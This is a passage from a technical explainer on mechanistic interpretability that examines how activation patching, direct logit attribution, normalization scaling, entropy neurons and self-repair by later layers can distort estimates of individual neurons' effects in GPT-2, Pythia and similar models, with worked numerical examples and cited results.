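In the first row, changing A in the clean run is enough to stop the later neuron from firing. Restoring A in the counterfactual run has no effect, because B still has its counterfactual value. In the second row, A and B are redundant, so changing A in the clean run has no effect, while restoring either one in the counterfactual run is enough to make the later neuron fire. Noising tests whether the clean activation is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. A score of zero in either direction doesn't show that a neuron is irrelevant.

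Denoising also attributes the effects of earlier components to a late neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation recovers the answer, because that activation already reflects the information the head copied. Restoring only the head's output isn't enough if "Peace" is still missing. Noising detects the head, the neuron and both words.

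Nanda considers sufficiency much stronger evidence than necessity in *Attribution Patching*, because an intervention can break a model for uninteresting reasons. He also warns that breaking a model can look like recovery. If the margin is x on the clean prompt and −x on the counterfactual, setting all the logits to zero gives a margin of 0, which counts as 50% recovery. The individual logits distinguish a patch that raises the correct token from one that merely stops the model from favouring the distractor.

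### Probability can hide a harmful component

Early work on factual recall measured a patch's effect by the probability of the correct token. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda compared this measure with the logit difference. Measuring by probability shifted the apparent location of factual recall towards the last token of the subject's name and failed to reveal a component that hurts the correct answer.

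This finding comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary", and "John" is the distractor. Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads that carry out most of this task in GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version. Name mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and two negative name mover heads make that name less likely.

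Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, then restored one head's clean output at a time. They counted a head as detected if its score was more than two standard deviations from the mean. They detected both negative heads by logit difference but missed head 10 in layer 11 by probability, where it scored −0.022 against a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015. The probability of "Mary" in the counterfactual run was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. When they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they could detect both negative heads by logit difference but neither by probability.

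The same problem affects a neuron that raises a distractor. If the correct token has almost no probability in the counterfactual run, inserting a harmful activation can hardly reduce it further. If the correct token has a probability of 0.99 in the clean run, removing a harmful neuron can raise it by at most 0.01.

The corruption method can even change the sign of a measured effect. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the second name, head 10 in layer 0 appeared to hurt performance. Earlier research had found that this head helps by signalling that a name is repeated, and the sign didn't flip when they replaced the name instead. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts how the model normally works. The name movers gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on clean prompts, but with noise they gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". This fits the explanation but doesn't establish why the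 sign changed for the early head.

### The " an" neuron

A small study patched individual neurons in GPT-2 Large to learn how the model chooses between the tokens " a" and " an", which both include the leading space. The clean prompt was about picking an apple, and the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made the model prefer " a". The margin here is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a".

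The researchers began with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to show what the model would predict there. Through the first 30 layers, the stream tended to move towards " a". The margin then jumped towards " an" after the MLP in layer 31, which suggested that this MLP was decisive. Restoring its whole clean output in the lemon run recovered only 49% of the gap between the two margins, while restoring one of its 5,120 neurons, number 892, recovered 50%.

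Patching one neuron can recover more of the gap than patching all of them together, because the other neurons may have the opposite effect. Once neuron 892 has its clean activation, the combined effect of the others is about −1% of the gap. This could be the sum of larger positive and negative effects, so it doesn't show that each of them has no effect.

The logit lens also shows everything that the MLP adds on the apple prompt, including whatever it would add on the lemon prompt too, while the patch measures only the effects of the difference between the MLP's outputs on the two prompts. If an MLP adds 1.5 to the margin on one prompt and 0.5 on the other, the lens shows a jump of 1.5, but a patch changes the margin by only 1.0 before later layers respond. Another possible reason, which the researchers suggested but did not test, is that the MLP in layer 33 adds to the logit of " a" in the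 lemon run whether or not layer 31 has been patched.

A recovery of about 50% calls for Nanda's check on whether the patch raises the correct token or only weakens the distractor. Other evidence favours the first explanation. Neuron 892 has a higher output score for " an" than for any other token, and no other neuron in the model has a higher score for " an". Across about 10 million tokens of varied text, " an" was the top prediction more often when the neuron was more active, and always at the highest activations. The direct projection and the patch therefore both indicate that this neuron promotes " an". The 50% figure comes from one pair of prompts and could differ for others.

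### The rest of the model affects the score

Even with the neuron, the two activations and the metric fixed, the patching result depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues separate this dependence from the result of patching in the other direction. Let Y(p, q) be the margin when the model runs on prompt p but one component has its output from prompt q. Then

```
NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, counterfactual)
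PIE = Y(counterfactual, clean) − Y(counterfactual, counterfactual)
INT = NIE − PIE
```

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the result of patching the clean run, and the pure indirect effect (PIE) is the result of patching the counterfactual run. Both include the component's direct path to the logits, because "indirect" has its causal-mediation meaning. The interaction (INT) is how much more the component's clean output helps when the rest of the model also starts from the clean prompt. For neuron A in the earlier table, the interaction is +1 when the later neuron needs both inputs and −1 when either is enough.

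The interaction exists because information also reaches later layers around the component, through the residual stream and through other components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

```
INT = δ_M · H · δ_B
```

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it. H is a matrix that measures how curved the margin is as a function of the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. If everything after the component is linear, H is zero, and both directions of patching give the same score.

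They measured the three quantities for attention heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each counterfactual prompt used three different names, so no name was repeated. S-inhibition heads, one of the groups in the table, steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

| Head | Role | Counterfactual run patched (PIE) | Clean run patched (NIE) | Interaction (INT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
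| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

The effect of head 6 in layer 9 changes sign between the two runs. Its clean output helps when the rest of the model runs on the counterfactual prompt, but in the clean run the model does better with the head's counterfactual output. Compensation by later components could cause such an interaction. The S-inhibition head shows the opposite pattern, contributing almost nothing in the counterfactual run, where there is no repeated name to suppress, and a great deal in the clean run. These effects are averages. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of PIE across pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

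Using more similar prompts reduces the problem. On a subject-verb agreement task where the prompts differ by one word, patching in the two directions gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's heads, with a correlation of 0.996. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with all names replaced. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 with replaced names. But patching between more similar prompts can miss relevant heads. With swapped names, patching the clean run would rank all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, outside the top 26.

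Components also interact, so their individual scores need not add up to their joint effect. In a task where GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the margin by 0.374 and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. On IOI, the heads outside the 26-head circuit contributed +1.44 as a group when the circuit was intact and −1.08 once it had been ablated.

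These experiments patched heads and whole MLPs, but the algebra also holds for a single neuron. Its δ_M is the difference between its clean and counterfactual activations multiplied by its output weights. A neuron usually changes the residual stream much less than a head does, so its interaction should usually be smaller too. The sign of its effect is no more reliable, though, because the effect shrinks along with δ_M while δ_B, the change in the rest of the model, stays about as large. Once the activations and margins are recorded, patching a neuron in both directions takes only one extra run, and it shows whether the sign depends on the prompt the rest of the model is processing.

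## Can the projection mislead when no later layers remain?

A neuron in the last MLP can have a DLA score and a measured effect with opposite signs, even though no later head or MLP can respond to it. Its output still passes through the final normalization, whose scale depends partly on the neuron, and then the softmax. The choice of baseline can also cause a disagreement, as before, but if both methods use zero as the baseline, only the normalization and the softmax can cause one.

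### A neuron can change the scale

Suppose the correct token's logit exceeds the distractor's by 6 before both are divided by a scale of 2, so the margin is 3.0. A last-layer neuron supplies 0.3 of the 6 and raises the scale from 1.8 to 2. DLA divides 0.3 by the recorded scale, which gives the neuron a contribution of +0.15. If the researcher sets the activation to zero and recomputes the scale, the margin becomes 5.7 / 1.8 = 3.17. The neuron's total contribution is therefore 3.0 − 3.17 = −0.17.

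The total splits into the DLA score and a second term for the change in scale:

```
total = m / s  −  R × (1/s₀ − 1/s)
      = 0.15   −  5.7 × (0.556 − 0.5)
      = 0.15   −  0.32  =  −0.17
```

Here m is the neuron's own part of the unscaled margin, R is everything else's part, and s and s₀ are the scales with and without the neuron. The neuron adds 5% to the unscaled margin but 11% to the scale, so the margin shrinks. The second term depends on R, which DLA ignores when it scores the neuron:

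| Unscaled margin from everything else | Margin with the neuron | Margin without it | DLA | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5.7 | 3.00 | 3.17 | +0.15 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| −5.7 | −2.70 | −3.17 | +0.15 | +0.47 |

In the last row, the rest of the model gives the distractor the higher logit. A larger scale brings the two logits closer together, so the neuron helps more than its DLA score indicates. A change in scale alone can change the size of a margin but can't reverse it, except in models such as GPT-2 whose normalization also adds a fixed bias. Scale changes mostly affect how confident the prediction is, and much less often which token ranks first.

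The example needs a neuron with a very large output. If the output is orthogonal to the rest of the stream, it has to be about 48% as long as the rest to raise the scale from 1.8 to 2. An output 5% as long would raise the scale by only about 0.1%. Freezing the scale should therefore introduce little error for most neurons.

### Entropy neurons

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that act mostly through the scale. They searched for neurons that have large output weights but move all the logits by nearly the same amount. DLA gives such a neuron a contribution close to zero to the logit difference between most pairs of tokens. Training penalizes large weights, so the researchers suspected that these neurons had some other use. Earlier work had called them entropy neurons because changing their activations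 changes the entropy of the prediction. Entropy is high when many tokens share the probability and low when one token has most of it.

The unembedding responds more strongly to some directions of the residual stream than to others. In GPT-2 Small, it barely responds to roughly a dozen of the 768 directions. These directions form an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into it. Their output increases the stream's norm without directly changing the differences between logits, and the normalization then shrinks all of those differences.

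To test this on 25,600 tokens of web text, Stolfo and colleagues replaced one neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. They measured this once with the scale recomputed (the total effect) and once with the scale frozen (which they call the direct effect, using the term more narrowly than it is used above). For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the effect with the scale frozen was only a small fraction of it.

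About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect depended on the scale in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but 30–40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models. These percentages come from averages of absolute changes in loss, so they don't show whether a neuron helped or hurt. They can also understate the scale's role when the direct and scale effects have opposite signs. For the margins in the example above, the same calculation would attribute only 10% of the effect to the scale (1 − 0.15/0.167), although the scale changed the margin by twice as much as the direct path did. This understatement matters less for a neuron whose direct contribution is close to zero.

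A closer look at one entropy neuron, number 2378 in layer 11, showed the sign of the effect. The researchers reduced the neuron's activation to its average whenever it was higher. They found that the neuron slightly raised the loss on tokens the model predicted correctly and greatly lowered it on some confident mistakes. In one text, the model wrongly expected "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the loss. This matches the table, where a larger scale hurts when the rest of the model is right and helps when it is wrong.

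The neuron matters most in repeated text, where the model can copy the next token from the first occurrence and becomes very confident. In a test where the input was a 100-token sequence repeated once, holding the neuron at its average from the first copy reduced entropy during the second copy by up to 70%. In naturally occurring repetitions, entropy fell by up to 20%. On such text, DLA would miss most of this neuron's effect on a margin.

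A similar effect appears in sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many separate features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined one in Gemma 2 2B and found that very few of its features aligned with the ten directions to which the unembedding responds least. Some of these few features changed the entropy far more than a random baseline, apparently through the normalization, while others had a negligible effect.

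### Measuring the error by removing the normalization

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the role of the scale by replacing it with a fixed average in GPT-2 models. They did this one normalization layer at a time and fine-tuned the model between replacements. The resulting GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, compared with 3.01 for a copy that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalization.

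They then compared DLA with the measured direct effect of each attention head. To measure the effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed the normalization and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. The average error of DLA, as a percentage of the average size of the direct effect, was:

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error of DLA | 95% confidence interval |
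|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Fine-tuned, normalization kept | 58% | 39–75% |
| Fine-tuned, scale fixed | 0% | 0–0% |

The zero follows from the algebra, since a fixed scale makes the final step linear. The 49% is more informative, but it doesn't carry over directly to a neuron's effect on a margin. A head usually adds much more to the stream than a neuron does and so changes the scale more. The error is also for a single logit, and part of it may be the same for the correct token and the distractor and so cancel in the margin. Stolfo and colleagues' results for random neurons suggest that the typical error for a last-layer neuron is small.

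Removing the normalization gives independent evidence about entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three strongest ones in the original GPT-2 Medium and in both fine-tuned versions. Replacing any one's activation with its average raised the loss in the original model, but the effect was much weaker after ordinary fine-tuning and disappeared in the version with a fixed scale. Fine-tuning therefore explains part of the drop, but the complete disappearance fits the claim that these neurons work through the scale. The fixed-scale model was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53, against 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the neurons' effect is probably not the only reason.

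For a neuron in the last MLP, a researcher can easily avoid the error by subtracting the neuron's output from the recorded final stream, then normalizing and unembedding the result, without rerunning any head or MLP. For neurons in earlier layers, this correction covers only the direct path. Rescaling also affects ablation experiments in those layers. When a removed component had lengthened the stream, normalization magnifies what remains, which is one source of self-repair.

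### Competition in the softmax

Even when DLA gives every logit contribution exactly, contributions of the same size can have very different effects on the correct token's probability. In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 5, 4 and −3, where the first token is correct, its probability is 0.73. Raising the second token's logit by 1 lowers that probability by 0.23, while raising the third token's logit by 1 lowers it by only 0.0003.

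If the distractor is the token that the neuron raises, DLA assigns the neuron −1 in both cases. The margin over the second token falls from 1 to 0 in the first case, and the margin over the third falls from 8 to 7 in the second. Both scores are correct, but the loss rises about 900 times as much in the first case because the third token has almost no probability. A neuron can therefore have a strongly negative DLA score for a chosen pair and do almost no harm to the prediction.

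A neuron that scores zero for one pair of tokens can still be harmful. If it raises the logits of the first and third tokens equally and the logit of the second by more, the margin between the first and third stays the same, but both lose probability to the second.

### Interference weights

In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for connections in a trained transformer that point at wrong tokens and serve no purpose. The model has a single layer, a residual stream of 256 numbers, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalization. To get units that are easier to interpret than neurons, they replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then multiplied out the model's matrices to get the strength of every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million "virtual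 weights" from 2.9 million parameters.

One such weight connects the input token "IN" directly to the logit of "utions". It is the largest positive weight from "IN" to any logit, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Its size probably comes from superposition, since 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions. The researchers call a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

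They scored the weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much a weight changes the predicted probabilities, in either direction. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a positive number means that the weight helps. For a weight that adds c to the logit of a token with probability p, the formulas are:

```
effectiveness = average of  ½ × p × (1 − p) × c²
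helpfulness   = average of  log(1 − p × (1 − e^(−c)))  [+ c if the token is correct]
```

In the three-token example, suppose a weight supplies the extra 1 on the second token's logit, which gives that token a probability of 0.50. The weight's effectiveness on this prompt is 0.125 and its helpfulness is −0.38. If the second token were the correct one, the helpfulness would be −0.38 + 1 = +0.62. A weight that supplies the extra 1 on the third token's logit has an effectiveness of only 0.0003 and a helpfulness of −0.0004. A single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and averaging over text combines these cases. For many of the weights, the researchers needed up to a billion tokens to determine the sign of the average helpfulness.

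The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, but it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". It is active, for example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where "E" should follow "IN". None of the model's three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path from the input favours " Mrs", the attention path favours "ely" and the MLP path favours "ATION". "E" wins because all three paths give it a fairly high score, while each path's top choice gets little support from the other two. Reading only the top token from each path would therefore suggest a wrong prediction, even though the model correctly predicts "E".

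Large weights can be helpful or misleading. A feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, and those weights are very helpful. A feature that responds to the ends of French words has its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and those weights are ineffective or harmful. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights appear at every size. Effectiveness separates them better at the top of its range, where the best helpful weights score at least ten times as high as any harmful ones. The two kinds mix in the middle of the range, so effectiveness can't replace measuring whether a weight helps or harms.

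To see how many weights matter, the researchers removed them in order, starting with the least effective:

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The full model's loss is about 3.4, so most weights contribute very little. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. The total harm from interference also seems small. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the negative helpfulness scores added up to about 8% of the positive ones. This may underestimate the harm, because removing weights one at a time ignores their joint effects.

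These scores describe connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, not MLP neurons. The scale plays no part because the model has no normalization. A single harmful connection wouldn't make a neuron harmful overall. But the "utions" example shows that a direct push towards a wrong token can be large and real and still have almost no consequence.

### Small changes that matter

The softmax can also magnify a contribution that looks negligible. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example of pouring milk into a "cup" or a "glass". If the two words are about equally likely, a small change in their logit difference can determine which ranks higher, even if the other logits hardly move.

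Xu tested this in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families with the normalization scale frozen. On each text, he took the part of the final stream that lies in the 5% of directions to which the unembedding responds least, and replaced it with its average over other texts. For comparison, he made changes of the same length along random directions. The changes in the weakest directions moved the logits less overall than the random changes did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. They replaced the most probable token in 25–48% of the texts, compared with 10–29% for the random changes.

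The explanation is which tokens differ along these directions. The overall change in the logits counts every pair of tokens equally, and nearly all pairs consist of implausible tokens. The change in the prediction instead weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities. Xu found that the weakest directions contained several times more of the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most probable tokens than their 5% share would suggest. The effect faded when he flattened the predictions by raising the softmax temperature. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss, and the median text showed little or none.

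This qualifies the idea that entropy neurons write into a null space. A neuron that hardly moves the average logit may still change the margin between the correct token and a close competitor. DLA for that pair would show the change, but a search for neurons with low average effects would not. However, Xu changed the whole component of the stream in these directions and didn't test single neurons. He also used a wider band than the dozen or so directions that Stolfo and colleagues identified in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest entropy neurons had no measurable effect on the loss once the scale was fixed, so their direct path seems unimportant. A direct path of this kind is more plausible in Pythia, where most of the entropy neurons' effect remains when the scale is frozen.

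### Neurons that GPT-2 predicts better without

If some neurons in the last MLP mostly push towards wrong tokens, removing them should improve the model's predictions. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports a small effect of this kind in GPT-2 Small. Balogh sorted 20 neurons in the last MLP into three groups by how often they fire when one of them, neuron 2123, is strongly active. He then set each group's activations to zero on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

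| Group set to zero | Neurons | Change in perplexity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | +0.2% | +0.1% to +0.4% |
| Differentiators | 10 | +1.3% | +0.9% to +1.7% |
| Specialists | 5 | −0.3% | −0.6% to −0.1% |
| All three groups | 20 | +2.1% | +1.6% to +2.5% |

The specialists respond to boundaries between clauses and paragraphs. Balogh suggests that the tokens they promote often conflict with the actual next token because what follows a boundary is hard to predict. He didn't test this by comparing each neuron's contributions to the correct token and to a distractor. The improvement is also tiny, about 0.003 in the loss, and was measured on a single type of text. These neurons may well help on other text or on particular tokens, and the group result doesn't show that each of the five is harmful.

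The three separate changes add up to +1.2%, but removing all the neurons together produces a change of −2.1%. No other neuron or layer changes when they are removed, so the difference must come from the normalization and the softmax.

Whether the last MLP helps also depends on the text. Balogh counted how many of seven other neurons, which are active on most ordinary text, fired on each token. When none of them fired, the MLP raised the probability of the actual next token by 0.187 on average. When all seven fired, it lowered that probability by 0.020 on average. Yet it improved accuracy on those same tokens, moving the actual next token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place only 3,530 times.

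Entropy neurons may explain some of this. Balogh's 20 neurons include at least four of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small. Neurons 2123 and 2910 are in the core, and 584 and 2378 are differentiators. Balogh concludes from the core neurons' output weights that they push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and". For 2123 and 2910, that describes only the small part of their output that reaches the logits directly. On tokens where 2123 is strongly active, the core supplies 54% of the MLP's combined output size, but removing the core barely changes perplexity, as expected if its neurons mainly lengthen the stream. Removing the core also raises perplexity by 2.4% where few of the seven neurons fire and lowers it by 0.4% where many do. Both changes would be expected if the core increases the scale, because a larger scale helps on uncertain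 predictions that turn out wrong and slightly hurts easy ones.

The same ambiguity affects another of Balogh's experiments. For each of 20 factual prompts, he used a gradient-based method to pick the 20 most influential neurons in the last MLP, then set them to zero. The probability of the correct answer rose on 17 of the prompts, and by 8.0 percentage points on average. Balogh attributes the increase to the neurons promoting common words, which compete with the correct answer. But he removed neuron 2910 on most of the prompts, and removing an entropy neuron can raise the probability of a leading answer without lowering any particular distractor's logit relative to the others. Repeating the ablations with the scale frozen would show how much of the 8 points comes from each mechanism.

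## How can later layers shrink or reverse a neuron's effect?

Changing the activation of a neuron below the last MLP layer also changes the outputs of later heads and MLPs. These changes can add to the neuron's direct contribution, shrink it or reverse its sign.

### The total as a sum of direct contributions

The final residual stream is a sum of outputs, so an intervention can change the margin only by changing some component's direct contribution or the normalization scale. The neuron's total contribution is therefore

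```
total = the neuron's direct contribution
      + the sum, over all later heads and MLPs, of
          (direct contribution in the unmodified run
           − direct contribution after the intervention)
      + a remainder for the change in the normalization scale
```

All the direct contributions use the scale from the unmodified run. McGrath and colleagues call the middle sum, with its sign reversed, the compensatory effect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole formula to margins. In GPT-2 XL, the formula's parts, computed separately, added up to within 0.004 logits of the measured total.

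### A reversal in numbers

At an activation of 3, the invented neuron adds 0.6 to the correct token's logit and 1.5 to the distractor's, so its direct contribution is −0.9. Now suppose that a neuron in a later layer responds to it. Each unit of the first neuron's activation raises the later neuron's activation by 0.8, and each unit of the later neuron's activation lowers the distractor's logit by 0.5. If nothing else drives the later neuron, its activation is 2.4 and it takes 1.2 off the distractor's logit. On a prompt with an unmodified margin of 2.0, setting the first neuron to zero has these results:

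| Run | Later neuron's activation | Margin | First neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.4 | 2.0 | |
| First neuron at zero, later neuron frozen | 2.4 | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| First neuron at zero, later neuron recomputed | 0 | 1.7 | +0.3 |

With the later neuron frozen, the correct token's logit falls by 0.6 and the distractor's falls by 1.5, so the margin rises by 0.9. When the later neuron recomputes, the distractor's logit rises by 1.2, which leaves the margin 0.3 below its original value. The first neuron's total contribution to the margin is therefore −0.9 + 1.2 = +0.3.

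The sign of the first neuron's total contribution depends on whether its direct effect or its effect through the later neuron is larger. Each unit of its activation lowers the margin by 0.3 directly and raises it by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through the later neuron. If the later neuron's activation rose by only 0.4 per unit instead of 0.8, the total contribution would be −0.3, a third of the direct contribution. At 0.6 per unit, the total would be zero.

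The same weights can also give different signs on different prompts. Suppose that other inputs hold the later neuron's activation down to 1. GPT-2's activation function never goes far below zero, so removing the first neuron can lower that activation by at most slightly more than 1. This restores only about 0.5 to the distractor's logit, and the first neuron's total contribution is about −0.4.

DLA and ablation score the two neurons differently. DLA gives the first neuron −0.9 and the later one +1.2, which add up to +0.3, the effect of removing both. Ablating the neurons one at a time gives +0.3 and +1.2, because removing either neuron removes the later one's +1.2. These scores add up to +1.5, five times the effect of removing both.

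### Relays, erasure and compensation

A later component can relay a neuron's signal, erase it, or compensate when the neuron is missing. Suppose a neuron directly adds 1 to the margin and one later component responds to it:

| The later component | Its contribution in the unmodified run | Its contribution after the ablation | The neuron's total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| relays the signal | +0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
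| erases the signal | −0.7 | 0 | +0.3 |
| compensates | 0 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

Erasure and compensation give the neuron the same direct contribution and the same total effect, so comparing DLA with ablation can't distinguish them. An erasing component already opposes the neuron in the unmodified run, while a compensating one starts to contribute only when the neuron is ablated. The later neuron in the reversal example is an erasing component, but it removes only the push towards the distractor.

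McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two cases with a model that outputs x plus a response to x, where x normally equals the input u. In the first case, the response is always −x, so the output is always 0. In the second, the response is 0 when x equals u and u otherwise, so setting x to 0 leaves the output at u. Setting x to 0 therefore has no total effect in either case.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count one component as erasing another only if the first responds to the second. Two components can also cancel because both respond to a third, one positively and one negatively. In that case, ablating one of the two doesn't change the other's output, so the ablated component's total contribution equals its direct contribution.

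### Removing whole layers and single heads

McGrath and colleagues measured how large these responses can be in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token with its outputs on 15 other prompts, one at a time. They then compared the change in the top token's centred logit with the layer's DLA score. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the DLA score. They had expected it to lower the logit by at least that much, because ablation might also disrupt later layers.

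They then computed every later layer's direct contribution before and after the ablation. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, which they called the Hydra effect. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

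The relationship between the attention layer's direct effect and the compensatory effect was strongest at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response there came from MLPs that erased less after the ablation. Much of the apparent compensation was therefore a weakening of opposition that existed before the ablation. In earlier layers, other attention layers contributed more to the response.

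These results concern whole layers and the logit of one token. Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for the smaller models. They define self-repair as the measured change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

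Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated attention head, and averaged it for each head over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head that seemed helpful raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect hardly predicted how ablation would change the logit. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a single mechanism or simple rule can explain self-repair, whereas Ahmad and colleagues attribute it to fixed couplings that are already active before any ablation.

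### Where the repair comes from

Part of the compensation for a removed head comes from the final normalization. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the normalization scales up every logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it scales up the logits by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5.

When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M's last attention layer with its output from unrelated text, the normalization scale shrank on 91% of the selected tokens. It shrank on 99% when they used the head's average output instead, and on all of them when they used zeros. Across models, normalization restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, with each token's share limited to between 0 and 100%. They treat this figure as a rough indication, and elsewhere in the paper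 they describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

The share should be smaller for a margin. Rescaling enlarges a margin in proportion to its size, so if the margin is 2.0, the same 2% restores only 0.04. Ahmad and colleagues measured a margin between true and false answers and found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. However, they swapped activations between matched prompts, which may not shorten the residual stream as much as removal does.

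Some of the repair comes from a few neurons. Rushing and Nanda removed a head just below the last MLP of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens on which that MLP repaired the most. On each of these tokens, the neuron that repaired the most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and it lowered it less once the head was gone. They call this anti-erasure. The MLP as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so the layer's total effect hid the neuron's opposing effect.

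A few neurons can account for a lot of the compensation when a head is removed. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens examined. Picking the top neuron after seeing the results exaggerates its importance, though, because other neurons change in the opposite direction. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60% of the neurons hardly change and that the remaining 40% change by small amounts that mostly cancel. The responsive neurons also differ between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

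An anti-erasure neuron has a negative DLA score for the correct token in the unmodified run, although it may only be offsetting part of an earlier head's large contribution to that token's logit. Ablating the neuron would still raise the correct token's logit if later layers didn't respond. These findings are about neurons that respond to the removal of a head, so they don't show how later layers respond when a researcher removes a neuron.

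Attention heads can also oppose earlier components. Gupta and colleagues studied copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have raised, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 XL, these heads lowered the margin by 0.41 on IOI prompts. When the researchers removed the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name, the margin fell by 0.97 less than the sum of those heads' direct contributions. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this difference, the net response of all other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalization for the remaining 0.14.

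### When repair exceeds the loss

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models of different sizes by ablating enough of these name-retrieving heads in each model to remove roughly the same direct contribution. They chose the heads using one set of prompts and measured the results on 2,000 others. They then repeated the ablation while holding the copy-suppression heads and selected backup heads at their outputs from the unmodified run.

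| Model size (parameters) | Direct contribution of the removed heads | Total contribution | Total with the selected later heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | +0.80 | −0.07 | +0.73 |
| 1 billion | +0.80 | −0.23 | +0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | +0.76 | −0.03 | +0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | +0.89 | +0.48 | +1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | +0.83 | +0.56 | +0.91 |
| 12 billion | +0.85 | +0.58 | +1.02 |

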